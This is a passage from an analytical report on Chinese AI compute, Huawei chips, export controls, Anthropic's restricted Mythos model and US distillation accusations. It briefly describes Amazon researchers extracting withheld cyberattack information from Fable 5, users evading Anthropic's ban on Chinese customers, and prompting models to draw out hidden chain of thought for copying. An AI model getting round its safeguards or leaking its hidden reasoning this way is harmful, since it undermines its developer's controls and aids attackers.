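| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above, that took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's training speed, the same 2,048 chips would have needed more than five months. So DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains to build bigger models rather than to reduce its total use of compute.

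DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents, which read far more text than they write. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) names computing, storage and data movement as the main obstacles to lower running costs. The model uses only 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt. It stores its cache in 4-bit numbers and shares parts of it between layers, which cuts the cache to 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes of fast memory per million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, about 390 gigabytes per million tokens, which is more than two H200s hold.

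Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has been less open about K3. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" over the model's predecessor, which roughly means that the company gets the same quality from less compute. The post does not give the number or type of chips, the hours or the cost, so nobody can use it to repeat the V3 calculation for K3. The figure of 104 billion parameters per token comes from the later technical report, also called *Kimi K3* (2026).

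Anyone may download Moonshot's K3, but few have the hardware to run it. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of ten 144-gigabyte chips before any input is processed. Moonshot recommends running the model on systems of 64 or more linked chips.

Alibaba also builds models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion of its 80 billion, and Alibaba said in September 2025 that training it took less than a tenth of the chip hours needed for an older 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion.

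### Huawei's chips

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. In September, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI computing, updated a study of Huawei's prospects. The study found that the 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

The 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP), the US measure, than the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025: about 8,000 (1,000 × 8) against roughly 12,000. The 910C has two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of these pieces. Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for the 950, and it cut each piece from about 665 to 400 square millimetres.

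Epoch thinks Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 to get more working chips out of each wafer. Flaws are scattered across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If 70% of chips the size of a phone processor (137 square millimetres) work, then at the same rate of flaws about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces would work, and only 18% of the 665-square-millimetre ones. Despite its smaller pieces, the 950 can do fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, while the 910C has no built-in support for the kind of 8-bit numbers DeepSeek uses.

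Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs by optical cable. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that the system could perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. But Huawei's system drew 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145, so Huawei's used about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China can handle the extra electricity demand better than most countries. TIME quotes the chip historian Chris Miller as saying that energy is the input on which the United States is least competitive. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some Chinese provinces had cut electricity bills for data centres that use domestic chips.

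The next system, due in late 2026, is to connect 8,192 chips. By Epoch's measure of arithmetic power, that equals about 4,100 H100s. A system this large suits a mixture of experts, because each chip can hold just a few of them. DeepSeek has worked out how fast the links must be. If a chip can send data for one group of experts while it calculates with another, the transfer costs no extra time as long as

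C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Here C is the chip's computing speed and B is its link speed. Processing a token in one expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the count of numbers that represent the token and d is the width of the expert (3,072 in V4-Pro). The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second and can send about a trillion bytes a second, so its ratio of C to B is about 1,000, well within the limit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, the method ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

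That margin may shrink in practice. The link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data bound for a distant chip must then pass through several layers of shared switches, where it may be delayed. Huawei has not published measurements showing how serious this problem is.

### From running models to training them

Software has been as much of an obstacle as hardware. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia system that most developers use. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

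Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models, but persuading a leading developer to depend on them has been harder. In May 2025 Huawei described a 718-billion-parameter model of its own that it had trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that in June 2026 a Huawei-led team adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. This was post-training, the refinement of a finished model, which accounted for less than 0.2% of the chip hours used to train DeepSeek's V3. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but still struggled with training.

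DeepSeek now seems ready to try again. Industry sources told a Chinese financial newspaper in November that the company would train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the 950 as the core hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, but its published work also suggests that it is moving towards Huawei chips. On 1 December it released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its customers. It said real-world use had proved that these chips could run models to the highest standards, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

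Specialists disagree about how mature Huawei's AI software is. Epoch says Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026) tested the 950 themselves, and in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* they describe Huawei's software as already mature. They expect DeepSeek to work mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. A full training run of V5 on Huawei chips would largely settle the disagreement.

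AI may also make it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia chips. Developers stay with Nvidia largely because switching means rewriting their kernels, the low-level programs that control a chip's calculations. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on kernels.

### Not enough memory

Huawei does not make enough chips to meet demand. Its Ascend 910C had sold out by late August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In 2025 the likely cause of a shortage was SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes. This raises costs and ruins more chips. JP Morgan estimated, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC. But SMIC has expanded, and SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that it would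 soon stop being the bottleneck.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and breaks the total down by where the memory comes from. The last column expresses the chips' arithmetic power as a number of H100s:

| Chip | Units | Memory | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 H100s |
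| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year would equal about 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much. More than a third of Huawei's new computing power would depend on foreign memory that it may not be able to replace. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026.

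The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, because Epoch assumed that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, would increase production sharply during the year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not said who supplied the HBM it sells under its own name. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory. Smugglers bring HBM into China through Hong Kong or attached to decoy processors.

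Huawei can charge high prices for its chips because Nvidia's are so hard to get. It raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, up 20 to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 and calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing for the money. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much, but Chinese companies cannot legally buy it. The nearest alternative is a black-market H200, which costs over $110,000 including its share of a server and provides less 8-bit computing per yuan than the 950DT.

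Huawei also competes with other Chinese designers for factory space and memory. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Epoch estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach only 11%. These forecasts depend on guesses about factories that do not yet exist. They also compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales, and they measure arithmetic speed, although many users care more about memory speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3%. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of several, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia.

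### Renting abroad and smuggling

Chinese companies can use far better chips outside China. A 2023 rule stops them buying controlled chips for their foreign data centres, but until Washington changed its policy in November 2026 they could usually rent chips they didn't own. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the project would equal some 82,000 H100s, nearly a tenth of Huawei's output for 2026.

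The greatest drawback of renting servers abroad is that a foreign government can end the arrangement. Chinese law also restricts the personal data that companies may send abroad, and huge training datasets are slow to transfer. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers.

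There is no reliable total for rented compute. Data-centre owners seldom name their customers, who may sign contracts through subsidiaries or intermediaries. Reported deals show that single companies rent tens of thousands of chips, but these deals cannot be added up because some were only planned and others may overlap.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 were H100s, together they could do about as many calculations per second as a million H20s, roughly the number Nvidia was expected to sell legally in China that year. If the true figure was closer to 10,000, smuggling added little to China's computing power.

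Court cases prove that chip smuggling happens, but they cover only the schemes that were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some falsely labeled. Buyers of smuggled chips pay far more than the normal price, get no help from Nvidia when the chips break, and can rarely gather enough in one place for a large training run.

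Smuggling has supplied silicon for Huawei's chips as well as bringing Nvidia's chips into China. Epoch says that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of silicon from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by The Decoder, Huawei stockpiled 2.9 million pieces of TSMC silicon in this way and relied on them for its 2024 and 2025 output.

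### Shares of compute and the gap between models

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the largest US cloud companies. By the same estimates, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The total US share must be higher, since other American companies own chips too.

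These shares are based on who owns the chips. China's share therefore excludes the chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia, so Chinese developers can use more than 5%, though how much more is unknown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same database, puts China's share at about 11% when measured by the electricity the chips draw. If both figures are right, Chinese-owned chips do less than half as much computing per watt as other chips.

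The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to an Epoch analysis cited by TIME. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning. Moonshot said K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but in Moonshot's own tests K3 beat both on one set of very long programming tasks, scoring 42 against their 35 and 39. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

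The gap was wider in outside tests of hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, reports that K3 completed a long simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary users can get from them.

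Several things help explain how Chinese developers stay so close to American ones with so little compute. They can learn from published research and from American models, sometimes by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Matching a result also takes less compute than reaching it first, because others have already run the experiments that failed. And benchmarks test one copy of a model on a fixed set of tasks. A shortage of chips mostly limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, which benchmarks don't measure.

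### Have the controls held China back?

Many Chinese developers have said that limited compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 attributed that model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

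A developer may blame a chip shortage for a disappointing model, or play the shortage down to attract investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. Six months later, Tencent said chip supply would keep its capital spending for the year below plan. The second statement is more convincing because it was awkward for Tencent to make.

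The failed training run at DeepSeek, the black-market prices and the HBM shortage support the developers' complaints. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment probably matter more than those on the chips themselves, because they limit what China can make as well as what it can buy.

But US controls explain only part of the gap in compute. Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had licensed. Chinese AI companies also have much less to spend. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of the top six at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Their orders show that Chinese companies would have bought many more Nvidia chips without the controls, but probably not as many as the largest US companies.

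The chip controls have reduced China's compute and delayed its AI progress by some months, though nobody knows how many. Chinese companies have still made models good enough for most uses and for some dangerous ones.

### Have they sped up self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had given Chinese rivals the spirit and government support to develop faster. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but there is evidence for his argument. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. DeepSeek's engineers now spend their time improving software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel say the two companies need each other, because Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute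 it needs". The faults DeepSeek finds also help make the chips easier for later customers to use.

Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance, however, and might eventually have barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres even without US controls. The controls made more difference to private companies, which had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Epoch notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

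The controls also have opposing effects on Huawei, because limits on finished chips create customers for it while limits on HBM and chipmaking machines stop it from serving them. The 950 is more Chinese-made than the 910C but weaker, so in performance, self-reliance has set Huawei back for a time. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that its chips were a generation behind and that it made up for this with mathematics and large clusters.

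Both claims can therefore be true over different periods. New demand for Chinese chips appears within months, but the factories, machines and memory to meet it take years. Until perhaps 2030, the shortage is likely to outweigh the stimulus. After that, China could have a complete chip industry that needs nothing from America, leaving little for US controls to restrict. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei is also stacking layers of circuits to make up for the machines it cannot buy, starting with phone chips in 2026, and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Epoch thinks it could eventually catch up, though probably not this decade.

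Whether Washington gains from this exchange depends largely on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come in the next few years, a period when China has a twentieth of the world's AI chips could be decisive. If progress is slower, or if the main benefits come from spreading ordinary models through the economy, as China's AI+ plan assumes, the United States may have given up a large market and its influence over Chinese technology for a temporary lead.

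## April to August 2026: Claude Mythos and concern in Beijing

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. It said the model was so good at finding software flaws that wide release would help attackers. It gave the model to a group of mostly American companies, and no Chinese ones, to use on their own systems. Until then, Beijing's main complaint about American AI had been about chips, which China could hope to make for itself in time. Mythos raised the more immediate worry that the United States could search the world's software for weaknesses before China had a comparable tool.

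### What Mythos found

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. A vulnerability that the program's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. Zero-days used to be so hard to find that a specialist could study a program for months without success. This limited the number of both serious attacks and repairs.

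Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical and nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, video software that many other programs use, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that makes its models much better at programming will probably give them similar abilities.

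The developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them, so outsiders could check the claims. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. At first, outsiders largely had to take Anthropic's word for the total of "thousands". But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, noted that independent tests also pointed to significant advances.

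In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all US classified systems in hours, and attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more measured version, according to exploringchatgpt's *Move Along, Nothing to See Here*. The official still confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the headline of OffSeq's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* (2026). Even the milder account would have interested Chinese officials, who have their own classified systems to protect.

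### Who got access, and why others did not

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, and to share what they learned with each other as far as they could.

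Anthropic justified holding the model back mostly as a way to give defenders a head start. Attackers could exploit the same flaws that the model helped defenders find and repair, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses. It also expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who did not care about using them safely. Before the release, Anthropic had been privately telling US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

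The independent developer Simon Willison thought it necessary for Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers under Project Glasswing (Willison, 2026). Schneier and Lie (2026) objected that a technology with such consequences should not depend solely on its maker's judgement, however well intentioned. They were writing about democratic societies, not China, but a foreign government has even less say than an American voter over what a company in California decides.

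Anthropic had a separate reason for refusing China. In 2025 it had barred companies under Chinese control from all its services, citing US national security. In its Glasswing announcement, it named China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a source of state-sponsored attacks, and said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Many Chinese companies had been getting around the ban to use Anthropic's ordinary models. In April the company began asking some customers for government ID and a photograph of themselves, which could shut those users out, as Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*.

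So a Chinese bank that asked for Mythos in April would have faced two obstacles. The first, the lack of safeguards, applied to nearly every company in the world, but the second would have remained even with better safeguards.

### Why Chinese systems might stay exposed

The fullest public statement of the Chinese worry came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a large Chinese security company that Washington put on its Entity List in 2020. Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) gives the text of his speech to a security conference on 24 June. Zhou said that Glasswing had by then grown to more than 200 organisations in 15 countries, all close US allies or operators of critical infrastructure. He complained that Americans could use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese systems, while Chinese companies were not even allowed to see it.

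Zhou called this a second "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups sat undetected inside Chinese networks for years, and he said 360 had needed 20 years to learn to catch them. In the second, the attacker uses machines to find the defender's weak points in bulk, while the defender still relies on a few experts working by hand. He also expected US agencies to turn Mythos into a weapon when they needed one.

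The worry is weaker for software used both in China and abroad, such as Linux, web browsers and FFmpeg. When a Glasswing partner publishes a fix for one of these, Chinese users can install it too, so China gets much of the benefit for shared software even though the programme excludes it.

But attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Zhou said AI could work backwards from a patch to a working attack within a day, so an organisation that takes weeks to install updates would be vulnerable for nearly all of that time. The US Federal Reserve and another bank regulator paused some security examinations so that banks could concentrate on fixing the flaws Mythos had exposed, according to Cyber Daily's *US banking regulators pause cyber exams to allow Mythos patching* (2026).

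Software made mainly for the Chinese market is worse off because no Glasswing partner has much reason to repair it. Beijing has been moving government offices and state companies onto such software for years as part of its push for self-reliance. That reduces the risk of a hidden American back door, but it also means those systems miss out on American repairs. Some products, such as the Kylin operating system, are built on Linux and so benefit from repairs to the Linux code, but Chinese companies are left to check the code they have added.

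The last group consists of flaws that someone finds and keeps secret. Intelligence agencies in several countries, including China, have long collected these for spying. Anthropic could not reassure Beijing about them with an announcement, because outsiders cannot tell how many flaws an agency is keeping secret.

### A request in Singapore

At least one Chinese request for Mythos came before Bloomberg's report in August. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises the *New York Times*, says a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment. The officials refused, and the White House National Security Council was alarmed when it heard.

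The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, in which people outside government discuss matters that officials may later take up. Unnamed US officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is plausible, because Chinese think tanks work closely with the state and governments use such meetings to try out ideas they can disown. But it is an inference by officials of a rival government, and the on-record facts are also consistent with a researcher making the request independently.

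Access to Mythos would also have created a problem for Beijing. Anthropic offered the model only through its own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a Chinese bank wanting to check its software would have had to send the code to an American company. The Chinese government suspected Nvidia's chips of containing back doors, so it was unlikely to want its power grid's software on those companies' servers. Chinese officials may have wanted to learn what the model could do, to use it on less sensitive programs, or to put the refusal on record.

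Washington had reasons for alarm besides general rivalry. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could have verified that a Chinese user was using Mythos only to defend its own systems. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products, including software, to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry, MIIT, within two days of learning of them. The state could therefore have learned of flaws that a Chinese company found with Mythos before anyone had fixed them.

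Chinese state bodies said little publicly about Mythos in these months. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 12, 2026* (2026), from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, covers Taiwan, Iran and soybeans but not Mythos. Spokespeople mostly answer journalists' questions, so the omission is weak evidence of the government's views. On 10 June the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), attacked Anthropic over a May policy paper that urged Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. The article was by staff reporters, so it carries little official authority, and its target was Anthropic's lobbying rather than Mythos.

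### Washington's order in June

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Zhou described Fable 5 as the civilian version, with safety restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to foreign users anywhere. According to Zhou, Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone until it reached a settlement with the administration.

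The government cited national security. The immediate cause seems to have been a test by Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give them information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it. Semafor reported another motive, a fear that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. According to a summary by AInauten, the White House did not confirm this. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, spoke publicly about the weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic disputed that explanation too, and said that China had not come up in its talks with the government about the order.

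The order applied equally to Britain, Japan and China, so it does not support the complaint that Washington was singling China out. But it may have worried Beijing more than being singled out would have, because it showed that Washington was willing to treat the use of a model like the export of a chip and could cut off foreign customers at very short notice. Zhou said the US government had seen "a new national-level strategic capability" and wanted to be the only one to hold it. He dismissed the safeguards as a pretext, arguing that people get round the restrictions on AI models all the time.

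Chinese developers stood to gain from the order. Fortune (2026) suggested that the episode could push foreign customers towards DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models no government can switch off once users have downloaded them.

### 360's answer to Mythos

Chinese security companies had reacted to Mythos well before Zhou's speech. On 17 April China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, repeated a description of Mythos as a nuclear-grade cyber weapon and called it both a source of pressure and an opportunity for Chinese firms with their own models. In May another security company, NSFOCUS (2026), published *Security Plan for AI Threats*, a response plan for defenders and software developers.

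Zhou went further and said that China must have its own Mythos. He announced a tool called Tulongfeng, which he said had the same capability as Mythos. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) reports that the tool found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which regulators confirmed. The flaws were in open-source code, operating systems, office software and platforms for AI agents. China's national vulnerability database rated several as high-risk.

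The 105 confirmed flaws, about 3% of the total, are reasonable evidence that the tool finds real problems in software people use. The rest may include flaws that regulators had not yet examined, flaws that 360 had not reported, flaws too minor to matter, and false positives. The announcement gives no way to tell these apart. It also omits the period over which 360 collected the flaws and how much of the work its human experts did.

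None of this supports the claim of parity. Anthropic described the thousands of flaws it found as high-severity, while 360 described only "several" of its own that way, so the similar-sounding totals are not comparable. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same programs with the same budget and count the serious flaws that outsiders could confirm. 360 offered no such comparison. Caijing published the article with a disclaimer that it was company publicity and that readers should verify it themselves. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, but it had named specific flaws in well-known programs, and outside testers had tried its model.

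Zhou said China should not copy the foreign approach of relying on computing power. He said 360 had instead built its tool by combining AI models with its experts' experience and a library of known flaws, and organising them as a team of agents. This approach suits a country short of chips, but it may work less well on flaws unlike any in the library, which are the kind that made Mythos famous.

He also launched a cooperation scheme called the Rock Shield in response to Glasswing. Its first members include the operating system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the processor designers Phytium and Hygon, and China Mobile's cloud business. Their products are the Chinese ones that an American programme is least likely to fix, so the scheme could be useful even if Tulongfeng is much less capable than Mythos.

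Z.ai, a Beijing developer, may have produced a stronger Chinese candidate. Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) reported at the end of June that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good as Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. Spotting a flaw is only part of an attack, though, and Moonshot's K3 was far behind the best US models at completing a long simulated attack. If GLM-5.2 is as good as that report suggests, Chinese defenders can check their code on their own machines without asking Anthropic for access, and criminals anywhere can use the model to look for flaws to exploit.

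### What unnamed sources told Bloomberg

Bloomberg reported on 4 August that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious about Mythos. Its sources were "people familiar with the matter", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. They said that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and other US frontier models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

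InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other US developers. Officials were drafting responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, as it had threatened to do in July. China might impose sanctions or add American AI companies to one of its restricted-entity lists. The sources also said that Beijing wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's planned visit to the United States on 24 September, and hoped for a "win-win" approach in the AI talks expected before the visit.

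Beijing can consistently call Mythos a weapon and ask to use it, because the model's main civilian use is repairing software flaws. Washington also treated it as both dangerous and useful, restricting it while American organisations used it for defence. Stan (2026), in *China champions open AI to the world*, points to a different tension, between Beijing's promotion of open, shared AI and its private fear of a closed model it cannot get.

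It is unclear from the report how senior the worried officials were or whether they agreed with one another. The timing also calls for some caution, because a story that Beijing was anxious but holding back, with countermeasures ready, would have been useful to Chinese negotiators seven weeks before a summit. The story could still be true, and the request in Singapore and Zhou's speech are consistent with it. In September, ChinaTechNews's *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) also described the Chinese authorities as wary of Mythos and other closed US models, and reported that the minister of state security had called for stronger AI security.

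The countermeasures would have done Anthropic little direct harm, because it does no business in China. Sanctions on an American company with Chinese customers or suppliers would do more. Beijing had recently retaliated against companies outside the original dispute. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and others to its list of firms it says support the Chinese military, and Beijing responded with export controls on two American rare earth producers.

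Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, was the only Chinese source to be named, and his concern differed from that of the unnamed officials. He said US AI companies can collect their customers' data and share it with the American government or military, and "you have to be careful". This concern applies to any popular American chatbot, and would remain even if Anthropic agreed to all of China's requests.

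The White House did not answer the question about access. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston said the administration was redoubling its innovation efforts to widen America's lead over the rest of the world, a statement unlikely to reassure Beijing. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 4, 2026* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, deals with the Philippines and an Ebola outbreak and does not mention Mythos.

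Meanwhile, officials had been talking to Alibaba and other Chinese developers about the risks of their increasingly powerful models. In late July Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is linked to the state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access based on each model's capability and risk. Anthropic had made much the same argument for Glasswing in April, and in October it divided access for security professionals into three tiers.

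## April to October 2026: US accusations of copying and Beijing's defence of its AI companies

While Chinese officials were asking why China could not use Mythos, the US government was accusing Chinese companies of using distillation, or training on another model's outputs, to copy the American models they could access. Washington began with a memo in April and by October had banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. Beijing denied wrongdoing throughout and warned of countermeasures when Washington threatened or imposed penalties.

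### Copying a model through its public interface

Business customers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it prompts and receive answers. They cannot copy the model itself, because its weights stay on the developer's computers, but they can copy much of its behaviour. To do this, an engineer writes many prompts on a subject such as programming, collects the answers and discards any that fail a check, such as code that does not run. The engineer then trains a second model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes operations that send millions of such prompts.

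The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and the engineer can use the grades as rewards in training. The stronger model's most useful outputs are often its reasoning steps, called its chain of thought. US developers often hide or summarise these steps, so copiers write prompts to draw them out.

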